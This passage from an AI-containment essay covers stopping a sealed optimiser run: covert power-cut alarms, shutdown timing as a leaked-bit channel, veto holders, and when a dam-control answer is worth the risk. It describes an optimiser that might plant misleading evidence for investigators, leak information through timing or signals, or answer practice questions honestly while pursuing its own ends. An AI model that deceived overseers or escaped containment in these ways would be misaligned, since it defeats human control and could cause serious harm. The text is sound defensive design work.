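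Stopping during the run is more complicated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity after a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its guidelines also call for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In a sealed run, investigating an alert would expose the operators to whatever the optimiser had arranged for them to find. Even a visible shutdown adds output bits. If the operators can see in which minute of a 100-hour run it happened, it adds up to 12.6 bits, which is more than the answer in case B contains.

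Alarms inside the seal should therefore cut the processors' power without alerting anyone. The gate has its own power supply, so it still sends the ordinary failure message at the usual time. Alarms that depend only on outside events, such as someone entering the exclusion zone, can stop the run openly. If a receiver outside the room picks up an unexplained signal from the machine, the operators should assume that the seal has failed, cut the power at once and use nothing from the run. A stopped run uses up its share of the bit budget, and nobody restarts it.

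Several people should each be able to prevent the run. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the guidelines, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't concentrated at one level of management. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger a pause, and that a board of technical experts have binding authority over major decisions.

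The natural veto holders for a sealed run are the people named in the last column of the safety case, the author of the dissent report and the risk owner. None of them should gain from the answer, and no executive should be able to overrule them. They should also collect some of their evidence separately, because reviewers who all read the same summary will miss whatever it leaves out.

### When not to run

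Help Net Security reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026 while it tested its safeguards and gathered evidence from smaller runs. Smaller runs can reveal faults in equipment and procedures, but they provide little evidence about whether a seal will hold a much stronger optimiser. Operators who wait for that evidence from smaller runs may wait indefinitely.

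Anyone can check the answer in Case A, but the run may still not be worth the risk. To find a disagreement between two controllers, the risk owner has to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the seal has a usable flaw. The engineers might get most of the benefit by testing both designs on millions of likely readings, or by writing a simpler controller that they can verify completely. If so, they shouldn't run the optimiser. If those methods have failed and the disagreement could cause a flood, the run is easier to defend, especially after the operators have replaced any supplier or inspector that two layers share.

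For case B, the operators can calculate how much trust they would need. Let h be the probability that the answer is sound, g the benefit of following a sound answer, and l the loss from the worst response in their table. If an unsound answer might be the worst one, following it is worthwhile only when

hg > (1 − h)l,  or  h > l / (g + l).

If the worst water level would do 99 times as much harm as a sound recommendation would do good, h has to be above 99%. The repeated check in case A supports a figure that high, but the operators in case B have no evidence for it, because the optimiser could have answered every practice question honestly and still chosen this answer for its own purposes.

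They can reduce l by shortening the table. Suppose the dam's engineers already consider 41 of the 255 levels safe. If the gate replaces any number outside those 41 with a failure message, the output falls from 8 bits to about 5.4, and the worst remaining response is tolerable. But the engineers could choose one of those 41 levels themselves. The run would only refine a decision they can already make safely, and it carries a one-in-1,000 risk of a breach, so they shouldn't run it. If they want the answer because it might lie outside the levels they consider safe, they still shouldn't run it, because they would be relying entirely on a number that nobody can check.
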